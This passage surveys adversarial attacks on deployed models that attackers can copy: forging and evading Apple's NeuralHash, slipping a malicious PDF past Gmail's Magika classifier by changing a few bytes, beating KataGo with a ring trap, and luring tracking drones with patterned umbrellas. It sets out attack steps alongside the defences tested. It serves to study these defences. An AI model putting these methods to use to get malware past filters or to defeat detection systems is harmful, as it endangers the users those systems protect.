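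| Evasion | Inputs and hashes only | Succeeded on all 10,000 pairs of images by blending a little of one into the other | Bhatia and Meng |
| Evasion | None | Flipping an image sideways changed 29 per cent of the digits on average | Struppek and colleagues |
| Forgery | Weights | Succeeded on 90.81 per cent of 10,000 images | Struppek and colleagues |
| Forgery | Inputs and hashes only | Found close matches but no exact ones | Bhatia and Meng |

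An attacker who only wanted to evade the matcher hardly needed a copy, since an ordinary image editor was usually enough. Having the weights made a large difference to forgery. Two unrelated images should agree on about 48 of the 96 digits by chance. The black-box forgeries scored about six standard deviations above that, or roughly 77 digits if each digit were an independent coin toss, but a successful forgery must match all 96. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the black-box search used only blends of 250 images, and a longer or better search might have succeeded.

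A forger also had to know which hashes to aim for, so the second condition, an input that makes the copy fail usefully, was harder to meet than the forgery rate of 90.81 per cent suggests. Because Apple kept the real database encrypted, Struppek and colleagues used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs instead. They pointed out that a criminal who already had abuse images could compute their hashes, some of which would probably be in Apple's database.

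### The check that Apple did not ship

Apple told Vice that the published code was a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one. This was a weak defence. The cryptographer Matthew Green expected the final version to have the same problem, and researchers could have extracted it too, since Apple intended to install it on every phone.

Apple's other, better answer was a second matcher that would run only on its own servers. The website Educated Guesswork quotes Apple's description of it in an analysis of the plan. Once an account passed the threshold, this matcher would compare the small versions of the account's images with the known abuse images before a person looked at the account's images. Apple said it had chosen the second matcher specifically to reject images that someone had altered to fool NeuralHash.

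The second matcher could do this only because Apple never shipped it. Suppose it also produced a 96-digit hash, and Apple had put both matchers on the phone. Together they would have amounted to one matcher with a 192-digit hash. A forger could have used gradients from both at once to alter an image until all 192 digits were right. This might have taken longer or left more visible marks, but it would have been the same attack. With the second matcher on a server, the forger had no weights to compute gradients from and couldn't see its hashes. He could only hope that an image forged against NeuralHash would also fool the second matcher. A defender can also hold something back by secretly changing a model's input, as Google has done with Gmail's file classifier.

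Nobody outside Apple could measure how often forgeries would also fool the second matcher, so the strength of this defence is unknown. It would also have failed if an employee had leaked the second matcher or a hacker had stolen it. Struppek and colleagues also suggested a hidden check on the server, but warned that it would reduce privacy, because a server can only check images that the company can read. Apple's design limited this loss of privacy by letting the servers decrypt only the matching images from accounts over the threshold.

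The human reviewers did not depend on secrecy. A forged image looks almost the same as the innocent original, so a victim would have trouble noticing it, but a reviewer would see that it was innocent. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at Berkeley, told Vice that forgers could do no more than annoy Apple's reviewers with junk images until the company learned to filter them out. That seems right for attempts to frame one person. But if many people had received forged images, the reviewers might have had too many to check, so the threshold and the second matcher would still have been useful.

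Neither the second matcher nor the reviewer helped against evasion, because they would check only images that NeuralHash had already matched. Apple would report an image only if all three agreed, so a forger had to fool them all, but someone hiding an image had to fool only NeuralHash. As Educated Guesswork noted, the system was not designed to stop evasion, since anyone could avoid it by not uploading photos to iCloud.

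Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, so nobody tried the attack on the complete system. The first condition clearly held for the version on existing devices, and the fourth would have held by design. The third would have been harder to meet than it was for malware, because a victim's phone would have had to upload at least 30 forged images.

The same defence would be of limited use to an army whose drones look for tanks, because an enemy would usually want to hide a tank rather than fake one. To catch a tank that the drones' model had missed, a second model at headquarters would have to examine everything the drones saw. Each drone would then have to send its pictures over a radio link, which the enemy could jam.

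## Gmail's file classifier and its public twin

Google published the weights for one part of Gmail's malware filter, so researchers did not have to buy a copy, as they did with Cylance's antivirus product, or extract one from a device, as they did with Apple's matcher. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) used the published copy to get a malicious file through Gmail. They then tested six ways to make Gmail's copy respond differently from the public one. The paper therefore tests in detail the fourth condition, that the other copies still respond as the captured one did.

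### How Gmail sorts attachments

Gmail receives too many attachments to run its most thorough malware scanners on all of them, so it checks them in stages. A fast scan looks for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, a small neural network called Magika, along with some older tools, identifies the file's type. Gmail then sends the file to a scanner designed for that type. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for a Windows program, the PDF may go to a scanner poorly suited to PDFs. The attacker then doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner, which would be much harder.

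Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) describe the network in *Magika*. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, however large, taking 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. It then gives a probability for each of 113 file types. Its weights take up about 1 megabyte. They trained it on 24 million files, and it scored 99 per cent on separate test files, using a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken identifications. Gmail's attachment scanner processes hundreds of billions of files a week. Fratantonio and colleagues estimated that Magika sends Microsoft Office malware scanners several million files a day that the older tools would not have sent them.

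Google released its file classifier, Magika, to the public in February 2024. In *Magika AI powered fast and efficient file type identification* (2024), Google announced that it used Magika to route Gmail's files, so an attacker knew where the public model might be useful. Fratantonio and colleagues warned that someone could use the public weights to find small changes to a file that would make Magika misidentify it.

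Nasr and colleagues guessed that Gmail was running the published weights. They sent several files through Gmail, which behaved similarly to the public version. They state that the two sets of weights were exactly the same at the time. All ten authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind during the research, so they were in a good position to know, but they were also testing their employer's product and their own remedy for it.

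### Thirteen changed bytes

The gradient attack described earlier moves every element of an input by a small amount. That doesn't work well on files, because a byte is a whole number from 0 to 255 and a program with every byte altered would no longer run. The researchers instead adapted a method for attacking language models, which makes large changes to a few elements:

1. Compute the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to each byte that he is free to change.
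2. Select the bytes with the largest gradients.
3. Try different values for each selected byte, and run every altered version through the model.
4. Keep the one change that does most to push the model towards a wrong answer, then start again.

They tested this on 1,130 files, ten of each of the 113 types. When they ignored whether the altered files still worked, changing 5 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify about 90 per cent of them.

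But an attacker needs the file to keep working. A PDF normally has to begin with characters that mark it as a PDF, and many formats record the size and position of their own parts, so one wrong byte can make a file unreadable. The researchers therefore changed only bytes that the program opening the file would ignore, such as comments in a PDF or the names of files inside a ZIP archive. Most common binary formats have room for over 1,000 such bytes near the start of the file.

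They tried this version of the attack on seven common formats, including PDFs, Word documents and JavaScript programs. When they changed 13 bytes, less than 1 per cent of what Magika reads, the attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time. With no limit on how many bytes they could change, it always succeeded.

The result for the seven formats would rest on only about 70 files, since the researchers used the same 1,130 files throughout. The 90 per cent is the share of files that Magika misidentified, and it doesn't measure how much malware would get past Gmail. Most of the test files were probably harmless, because many came from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and Fratantonio and colleagues had left out any of those that a program flagged.

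### One malicious PDF

To test the whole system, Nasr and colleagues got permission from the Gmail team and emailed a malicious PDF to an account they controlled. They picked a PDF that popular antivirus programs had failed to detect, so that Gmail's signature scan would not stop it before it reached Magika.

The researchers' main obstacle was the file extension, the letters after the dot in a file's name. Gmail refuses any attachment whose name ends in .exe, the usual extension for a Windows program. It also seems to send any file ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner, however Magika classifies it. The researchers therefore removed the extension and altered the PDF so that both Magika and the older identification tools would misidentify it. When they emailed the file, Gmail delivered it.

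A file without an extension is less dangerous to its recipient. The altered PDF still opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux that can choose a program based on a file's contents. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to put the extension back.

This demonstration shows that the full attack was possible, but it used only one file, so it doesn't show how often the attack would have worked. There is no sign that criminals used it. According to the paper, attackers have very rarely used gradients against a working product, and the usual explanation is that they have easier methods. But Magika made gradients more attractive than usual, because its weights were freely available and fooling a 1-megabyte model could save an attacker from having to fool a specialised scanner.

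### Retraining the private model

Withdrawing Magika from the internet would not have removed the copies people already had. Google could instead keep publishing one model and run a different one in Gmail, but it had to find out how different the private model needed to be.

The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the private model's design, how Google trained it and which defence it uses, and who can collect similar training files. He lacks only the weights and whatever Google chose at random or kept secret. He therefore trains a substitute model and relies on attacks that fool it also fooling Gmail's.

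The simplest defence is to train the same design again from a new random start, with the training files in a different order. The new model does the same job equally well, but an attack built on one substitute succeeded 35 per cent of the time with 10 changed bytes, compared with about 90 per cent when the attacker had the identical model.

A 35 per cent success rate is still high for someone who sends malware in bulk. If each of five different files independently has a 35 per cent chance of getting through, at least one will do so 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.65⁵).

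He can also train more substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them at once. At each step he computes the gradient of their average error. The two toy models from earlier, with scores of 2a − b and 2a + b − 2, can serve as his substitutes. Suppose the private model, which he can't see, has the score 2a + 0.5b − 1.5. All three scores are 1 at the point (1, 1), so all three models classify it as a target.

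If he uses only the substitute 2a − b, a step of 0.6 takes him to (0.4, 1.6). The private model's score there is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.1, so it still detects a target. If he uses both substitutes, their gradients, (2, −1) and (2, 1), average to (2, 0), so he leaves b alone and lowers a to 0.4. At (0.4, 1), all three models give −0.2. He has evaded the private model without seeing its weights, because lowering a has the same effect on every model trained for this task, while the effect of b varies between them.

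Magika's weaknesses were partly shared in this way. As the researchers added substitutes, the success rate approached that of a direct attack on the private model. Training the substitutes also takes fairly little computing. Fratantonio and colleagues trained Magika in 6 days and 21 hours on one consumer graphics card, going through the data 30 times. Each pass took about five and a half hours, and the model was very accurate after the first few. An attacker who accepted slightly worse substitutes could therefore train one in a day.

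### Changing the design or the input

Google could also give the private model a different architecture, meaning a different number, type or size of layers. An attacker with one substitute model of the wrong architecture had to change more bytes to succeed. Nasr and colleagues then trained substitutes with a variety of architectures, each at least 95 per cent accurate, and attacked them all together. This worked better than using one substitute, but they say it can't guarantee success against a defender with a lot of computing power.

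A defender can also hide which bytes the private model reads. The model might skip the first 200 bytes of a file, for example, and take its middle section from slightly further along. Changing bytes that the model never reads has no effect on its output, so attacks built on one substitute succeeded far less often. But an attacker can train substitutes that each read from different places, then look for changes that fool most of them. When the researchers trained up to 4,096 substitutes, the success rate rose above 90 per cent.

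The attacker can save some of this work by finding out where the model reads. He sends test files with the contents shifted by different amounts and notes when the model's output changes. If each of the three sections could start in any of 500 places, there are 125 million combinations, but he needs at most 1,500 trials if he can test the sections one at a time. Such trials might be harder against Gmail itself, because a sender doesn't directly see which type the model has assigned to his file.

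### Training against the attack

Adversarial training is the most successful general defence against adversarial inputs. The defender alters training examples to fool the model, labels the altered versions correctly and trains the model on them along with the originals. The researchers trained private models this way against attacks that changed up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes.

The models became more resistant to attacks within the limit used in training. But once the attacker changed more bytes than that, his success rate rose to nearly 100 per cent. Raising the limit also made the model worse at its ordinary job:

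| Bytes changed in the training attacks | Accuracy on unaltered files |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 per cent |
| 10 | 97 per cent |
| 15 | Below 90 per cent |

A drop of two percentage points in accuracy is large for Gmail. If the same drop occurred on real mail, Gmail would misidentify 2 billion more files for every 100 billion it processed. An attacker loses much less by changing a few extra bytes, since nobody looks at the comments in a PDF.

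He can also adversarially train his own substitutes. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared attacks built on 36 image-recognition architectures and found that those built on adversarially trained models transferred significantly better than those built on ordinary models. Nobody has shown this for file classifiers, but if it holds for them, adversarial training would help the attacker as well as the defender.

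### Making the gradients dissimilar

A defender can change the published model instead of the private one. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin studied companies that run a large model on their servers and put a smaller version on customers' phones (*Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, 2022). An attacker who had the small version needed only a tenth to a hundredth as many queries to fool the large one. Some attacks built on the small model worked on the large one every time.

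Their remedy, similarity unpairing, is to train the published model a little further so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. The training minimises

classification error + λ · similarity of the gradients,

where λ sets how much weight the defender gives to similarity. Nasr and colleagues measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A cosine of 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles, in which case a small step along one model's gradient has almost no effect on the other model's score. For the toy gradients (2, −1) and (2, 1), the cosine is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, so an attack on one still has some effect on the other.

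In the 2022 experiments, unpairing reduced the transfer of attacks by 50 to 80 per cent. It also helped with Magika at first, with little loss of accuracy. But an attacker who knew about the defence could unpair the published model many times and attack all the resulting versions together. With enough versions, the attacker again needed far fewer changes to succeed 90 per cent of the time. Unpairing makes the private model differ from the one Google publishes, but the private model can still resemble others that someone trains from the published one.

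Hong and colleagues describe a simple way to remove the problem completely, which is to train the public model from scratch, on different data and with a different design and method. Publishing it would then give an attacker only what he could have made himself. They rejected this because it doubles the defender's work and usually makes the small model less accurate. Their standard for safe publication is still useful. The private model doesn't have to resist every attack, as long as the public model doesn't make attacks easier.

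### Encrypting the input

The defence that Google adopted uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used encryption method. The program divides the 1,536 bytes that Magika would normally read into 96 blocks of 16 bytes and scrambles each block with a secret key. Google trains the private model on files scrambled with this key, so the model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes.

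AES scrambles each 16-byte block in repeated rounds. Each round replaces the bytes using a fixed table, rearranges and mixes them, and combines them with part of the key. Ordinary encryption uses at least ten rounds, after which the result looks random. A model would learn very little from that, so the researchers used only one round. They also scrambled each block separately, so identical blocks always give the same result and a PDF's opening characters still form a recognisable pattern. Accuracy fell considerably when they used more rounds or made each block depend on the one before it.

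One round would be far too weak to protect a message, because someone with a few blocks and their encrypted versions could work out the key. But someone attacking Gmail's classifier never sees the encrypted versions. The extra step takes less than a millionth of a second per file.

The researchers gave their attacker 512 substitute models, each trained with its own key, and had him build files that fooled all of them. Files with 50 changed bytes fooled the private model only 20 per cent of the time. Some of those successes probably didn't depend on the substitutes, since changing many bytes at random also made the model fail sometimes. Changing 5 bytes had been enough to fool the original Magika 90 per cent of the time.

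Extra substitutes help much less here than they did against hidden input positions, probably because a nearly correct key is no more useful than any other wrong key. A substitute that reads from byte 210 is useful against a model that reads from byte 200 because both read mostly the same bytes. But a substitute with a slightly wrong key gets different data, so its gradients are a poor guide to the private model. Even the shortest AES key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3 followed by 38 zeros, and 512 substitutes cover almost none of them.

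The test assumed an attacker with considerable resources. At the speed of the original training, 512 substitutes would take nearly ten years to train on one graphics card, or about five weeks on 100 cards. A state or a large company could afford to train that many and far more. The result would be more convincing if people outside Google had repeated it, but they can no longer download Gmail's model to test it.

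Nasr and colleagues report that Google put the defence into Gmail before they published, and that their earlier attacks no longer work there. Google has continued to develop the public version, Magika. According to *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), it recognises more than 200 file types, and people download it over a million times a month.

The method may not work as well for other tasks. The researchers suspect that it suits Magika because file types differ so much that their patterns survive the scrambling. Recognizing a tank in a camera image is harder, because the tank can appear anywhere in the picture and at any angle. Milder scrambling may be enough for pictures, however. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) proposed using a secret key to transform small blocks of an image while leaving each block in place, which was meant to keep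 accuracy high.

### Where the key is stored

All of this depends on the attacker not having the private model. Nasr and colleagues state that an attacker with full access to the system, including its weights and key, could still succeed. He could scramble his own files exactly as Gmail does and use the model's responses to choose his changes. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020), which proposed a similar defence for images, recommended storing the key securely on the provider's server.

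Google can do this because Gmail's classifier runs in its data centres. A drone that has to recognise targets without a radio link must carry both its model and its key, because it has to scramble each picture before the model can use it. If the whole fleet shares one key, a captor who extracts the key and the weights can attack every drone as if the encryption were not there. The owner could give each drone its own key, but would then have to train a separate model for each.

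Even if the key were sealed in protected hardware, the captor would still have black-box access. *Ensemble of Key-Based Models* points out that key-based defences don't stop black-box attacks that work without gradients, because these don't need the key. Nasr and colleagues accept that a large enough black-box search could defeat their defence too. An attacker targeting Gmail would have to send his trials to Google, which could notice thousands of strange attachments and close his accounts, but the captor of a drone can run trials unobserved, as can the buyer of the self-driving car.

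## A superhuman Go program beaten by studying a fixed copy

A highly capable model can still have a weakness worth finding. Go is a good test of this because the best Go programs are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program against a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest Go program that anyone could download. Their program beat KataGo in nearly every game, yet it played so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

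In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo usually also searches ahead before it moves, using the network to evaluate possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move, so one visit means no search.

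Go players have ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result. If the gap is d points, the weaker player should win a share of games equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Wang and colleagues rated KataGo at about 4,500 points with 512 visits, when the best human was rated 3,845. At that gap, the best human should win about 2 per cent of games. KataGo is even stronger with 4,096 visits, but the attacking program won 97 per cent of games against it at that setting.

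### Training against a frozen copy

KataGo's weights are public, but the researchers chose not to use them directly. Their program could run any position through KataGo's network and see the outputs, but could not compute gradients. This is black-box access with unusually full outputs, because the program saw the probability of every move, not just the one KataGo chose. A captor who could see only the machine's chosen moves might first have to train an imitation of its network, which the researchers expected to take a very large amount of play.

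A single altered input is not enough to win a game of Go. The attacker needs an adversarial policy, which is a strategy for choosing moves that makes a particular opponent play badly. The training worked like this:

1. The attacking program starts with random weights and plays a game against the frozen copy.
2. Before each move, it searches ahead. On its own turns in the search, it looks for moves that lead to good results. On KataGo's turns, it runs the position through KataGo's network and picks a move according to the probabilities that come out.
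3. After the game, the program trains only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a harder opponent. At first these are later versions of KataGo, and then the same version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits.

An opponent without a copy could not carry out the second step and would struggle to get enough games for the others, since the attacking program played about a million. The program also adapted to whatever KataGo did, so the randomness in KataGo's choice of moves gave little protection.

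The first attack made KataGo pass too early, ending the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had useful moves, and the attack then lost all 1,000 test games. But the new rule created another weakness, because in some positions passing is the only safe move. The researchers also trained a new attacking program against the corrected KataGo, and that program found a more serious flaw unrelated to passing.

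### The ring of stones

KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a closed ring. The attacking program places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The attacking program then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the attacking program captures the ring.

In one game the researchers analysed, the attacking program began the small group on move 20 and started to surround KataGo's stones on move 74. KataGo could still have saved them just before move 189, with moves that a human with a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring.

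David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts the empty points next to a ring more than once, as information travels around the ring and back to where it started. The ring would then seem much safer than it is. The researchers found some support for this when they broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone. The change barely affected the real state of the game but greatly altered the network's evaluation.

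More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacking program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100 per cent |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97 per cent |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 per cent |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 per cent |

The last two figures are uncertain by 10 percentage points or more because they rest on only 50 games each. But 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer, so few owners could run more. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a better move in five positions where it had made its losing mistake, but it chose a losing move in all five.

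The attack took about 2,223 GPU-days to train, each a day's work by a single V100 graphics processor. A captor with 100 such processors could do this in about three weeks. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and a later, higher estimate of KataGo's training lowers the figure to 10 per cent. With half as much training, the attack won 94 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

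Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited either weakness. This is evidence that studying a copy systematically can reveal weaknesses that years of ordinary use do not.

### A person learns the trick

The researchers also tested their program, without retraining it, against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program. The attacking program was also at a disadvantage because it still planned its moves by predicting what KataGo would do, even though it was playing a different opponent.

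Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did much better after studying records of the attacking program's games. Using the same trap without any computer help during play, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program run by someone outside the team, the strongest available on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. He then beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they had 100,000 visits per move.

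Pelrine could adapt the idea to each opponent, whereas the attacking program had learned to exploit the particular way KataGo plays. Other players have since used the trap to beat several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose code is unpublished. A captor may therefore be able to find a weakness in one system and teach people to use it against others that no one has captured. The Go programs probably share this weakness because their makers trained them in similar ways, so a weakness found in one system might not exist in less closely related ones.

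### Can the owner patch it?

Wu began patching KataGo in December 2022. He picked positions from the researchers' games where the trap was under way, and had KataGo start 0.08 per cent of its training games from them. By May 2023, the original attack won none of 400 games against KataGo with search.

Wang and colleagues then trained their attacking program further, against the patched networks, and it started winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest against later versions. The table gives the results for attacks that used a ring:

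| KataGo network | Training against rings | Attack's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97 per cent | 72 per cent at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47 per cent | 17.5 per cent at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65 per cent | 27 per cent at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75 per cent | 56 per cent at 65,536 |

The win rates after May 2023 show that an attacker who could study the newest version kept finding a way to beat it. The rise in those rates does not prove that the patches were getting worse, because the researchers trained each attack differently. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness in the December 2023 network. The network gave away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from making the capture it needed. The attack that exploited this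 weakness won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two newest attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift of two stones no longer worked at all. The researchers then adapted an older attack to the May network with only 293 more GPU-days, less than 1 per cent of the computing that had gone into KataGo by then. The researchers could reuse their work on the earlier attacks, which was most of the work required.

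In all these contests, the attacker could study the patched version, but someone who captures a drone may not be able to. If the owner sends new weights to the rest of the fleet, the captor still has the old ones. The KataGo results suggest that a good patch would stop most of the attacks already prepared, and the captor would need to capture another machine to study the new weights.

The owner also has to know what to patch. Wang and colleagues gave Wu their game records, which an enemy would not do. An ordinary update may leave the weakness in place. The last KataGo network from before the patch was larger and six months newer than the one they had originally attacked, but with 200 visits it still lost all 50 games to the original attack.

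### Stronger defences

Tseng and colleagues also tried to find every variation of the attack before an enemy could. They trained KataGo against the latest attack, trained a new attack against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat the attacks from earlier rounds almost every time, but the last attack still won 59 per cent of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. To a human, the variations looked much alike and were about equally easy to avoid. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule.

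The defence did help against a new attacking program that Tseng and colleagues trained without showing it any of the intermediate versions. This attacker won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. However, the improved KataGo was weaker in ordinary play, losing 66 per cent of its games against the original KataGo. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, so the defender's main difficulty was discovering weaknesses.

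Changing the architecture did not remove the weakness either. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbouring areas of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The original attack won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. The researchers now suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, since a program that plays only itself may rarely have to defend a ring.

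The patches may at least have made the weakness harder for a person to use. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a game in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 network, which was playing without search. According to the site, the human must play more precisely when the network searches more, and the method is difficult to learn.

It is unclear whether KataGo still has the weakness. Wu began releasing larger networks in May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues did not test, and there appears to be no published test of the attack on anything newer. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the 97 per cent win rate, but that figure comes from the 2022 network.

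### How far Go resembles a conflict

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should favour the defender. An attacker can make only legal moves, the program is already much better than any human, and learning to resist attacks need not conflict with playing well. They argue that if defences fail even in Go, more complicated tasks will probably be harder to defend.

But Go also favours the attacker. Its rules are exact and public, so an attacker can play a million practice games on a computer under the same conditions as a real match. Someone who captured a drone would have to simulate the terrain, the weather and the other machines, and an attack that relied on a mistake in the simulation would fail in the field. An army that tries a trick and fails may also lose people and reveal the trick, while a Go player can ask for a rematch.

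KataGo also kept the same weights from game to game and had no memory of earlier defeats. A human champion who had lost two large rings of stones would probably avoid making a third. Tseng and colleagues suggested, as a defence, a program that learns from its defeats during a contest, but neither team tested one, so its likely effects have to be inferred.

If copies could learn from each other's defeats, an attack would work only until the remaining copies were updated. In the first round of the repeated training, KataGo's results against the known attack stopped improving after 14 GPU-days, which 100 GPUs could complete in a few hours. If a captor attacks 20 machines a day and the owner needs five days to work out what happened, retrain the model and send out new weights, the owner loses at most 100 machines, whether the fleet has 200 or 10,000. A captor who expected this would try to attack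 the whole fleet on the first day, before the owner could update it.

Such learning would also require a record of each defeat. Wu could replay every move of a lost game, but a destroyed drone may send back nothing about what defeated it. If each machine learned only from its own experience, the copies would gradually diverge from the captured one, but the others would learn nothing from a machine destroyed in its first encounter. An enemy could also stage encounters to teach the fleet the wrong lesson, such as ignoring a signal the enemy plans to use later.

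## Camera-guided drones attacked from a purchased unit

A Go program receives an exact description of the board, but a drone has to rely on its camera. The closest published experiment to the military form of the captured-copy argument is *FlyTrap* (2025), in which Xie, Fakih and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, used a patterned umbrella to draw person-following drones towards whoever was holding it. They presented the work at a security conference in February 2026.

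In their scenario, an attacker first buys the same kind of drone as the victim's and recovers the model it uses to track people. The researchers assumed this step and did not carry it out. They built their attacks on models whose weights anyone can download, then tested their umbrellas on three commercial drones whose weights they did not have.

### How the drone keeps its distance

The drone's operator draws a box around a person on the controller's screen. A neural network called the tracker uses the boxed image as its reference. In each later picture, it draws a box around whatever matches the reference best and gives a confidence score. The drone turns to keep the box in the centre of the picture and flies forwards or backwards to keep it the same size. When the person walks away, the box shrinks, and the drone follows until the box returns to its original size.

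A drone that works this way infers its distance from the size of the box. An attacker who shrinks the box can therefore make the drone come closer while he stands still. An object's size in a picture is proportional to its real size divided by its distance. Suppose the person is h metres tall, the drone starts d₀ metres away, and the umbrella makes the tracker draw its box around a patch b metres tall. The drone then flies forwards until its distance is

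d = d₀ · b / h.

If a person is 1.7 metres tall, the patch is 0.5 metres tall and the drone starts 12 metres away, the drone stops about 3.5 metres away. To bring it within half a metre, the patch would have to be only 7 centimetres tall, and the camera might not show that clearly from 12 metres. Some of the researchers' patterns therefore shrink the box further as the drone approaches, while others hold it on one fixed patch.

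Drawing a drone closer is useful if it is watching someone from a distance, because that person can then catch it with a net or knock it down. But this only helps a drone that is meant to crash into its target, so someone facing one would want the tracker to lose him instead. Earlier researchers had made trackers lose their targets, but with screens, projectors or small sheets of paper, which are hard to use outdoors against something in the air.

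### Attacks built from the weights

The researchers attacked MixFormer, a transformer tracker, and three versions of SiamRPN, an older convolutional design. They filmed four people in four places from the air, used some of the videos to build the patterns, and digitally added the umbrella to different videos for testing.

They scored each pattern by the share of video frames in which it shrank the box enough while the tracker stayed confident, averaged over strict and lenient definitions of success. By their reckoning, a pattern that always halved the box but never did better would score 50 per cent. For comparison, they also tested umbrellas that simply carried a photograph of a person. The table gives averages over the four trackers:

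| Pattern on the umbrella | Familiar person and place | New place | New person | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking pattern | 53.6 per cent | 61.8 per cent | 56.6 per cent | 34.0 per cent |
| Photograph of a person | 36.0 per cent | 27.3 per cent | 15.0 per cent | 12.6 per cent |

Each column uses different videos, so the higher score in new places does not mean that unfamiliar surroundings helped. The last column is the most relevant to a fleet, because an attacker can rarely prepare for a particular person in a particular field. The attack lost over a third of its score there but still did much better than the photograph. But the evidence is thin, because the test included only two new people, two new places and six videos that combined them.

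In simulations, the patterns worked about as well when the umbrella pointed up to 10 degrees away from the drone as when it pointed straight at it, and became much less effective only at around 30 degrees. Tests with a separate camera suggested that the patterns work at up to 20 metres, the usual limit for consumer drones that follow people, and that some may work at 30 or 40. Xie and colleagues also mention a police drone with a zoom lens that can track a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away, but they did not test the attack near that range.

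There is less evidence about how lighting affects the attack. UC Irvine (2026) states that the attack can work in various weather and lighting conditions but gives no figures, and the researchers did not report success rates at different light levels.

For a physical test, the researchers printed the umbrellas and built a drone that ran each of the four trackers. For safety, someone carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, until the box regained its original size, which is where a flying drone should have stopped. They did this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, with the same person and place as in the videos they had used to build the patterns.

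The researchers counted three outcomes: coming within 9 metres, the range of a net gun; within 6 metres, where an attacker could project false images into some drones' cameras; and within half a metre, where he could hit the drone. Every pattern brought the drone within 9 metres every time, but some trials had started closer than that, so the half-metre result is more informative. The two shrinking patterns brought the drone that close from all seven starting distances, and the fixed patterns never did. Seven out of seven is still a small sample. If the true success rate were only 65 per cent, seven successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

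### Three commercial drones

For the commercial drones, the researchers reused umbrellas they had built against the public trackers, without using extracted weights. They flew the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 against these umbrellas ten times each. One umbrella, with a fixed pattern built against MixFormer, worked on all three drones, and the others failed.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 metres | Within 6 metres | Within 0.5 metres |
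|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | 60 per cent | 30 per cent | 0 per cent |
| DJI Neo | About 2 metres | Already closer | Already closer | 60 per cent |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 metres | Already closer | Already closer | 80 per cent |

The two smaller drones follow people so closely that even a fixed pattern can bring them within reach. With the patch in the earlier example, a drone that started 2 metres away would stop at about 0.6 metres. The researchers also suspect that these drones lack a check that the Mini 4 Pro has, and so rushed to catch up with a person who seemed to be getting away. A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the drones in ten tests, so the approach was caused by the pattern rather than by merely hiding the person.

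The successful pattern looked roughly like a standing person. Any system that tracks people probably responds to that shape, much as every toy model in the earlier example responded to the input a. This would explain why the attack worked on products from two companies even though the researchers had not seen either company's models.

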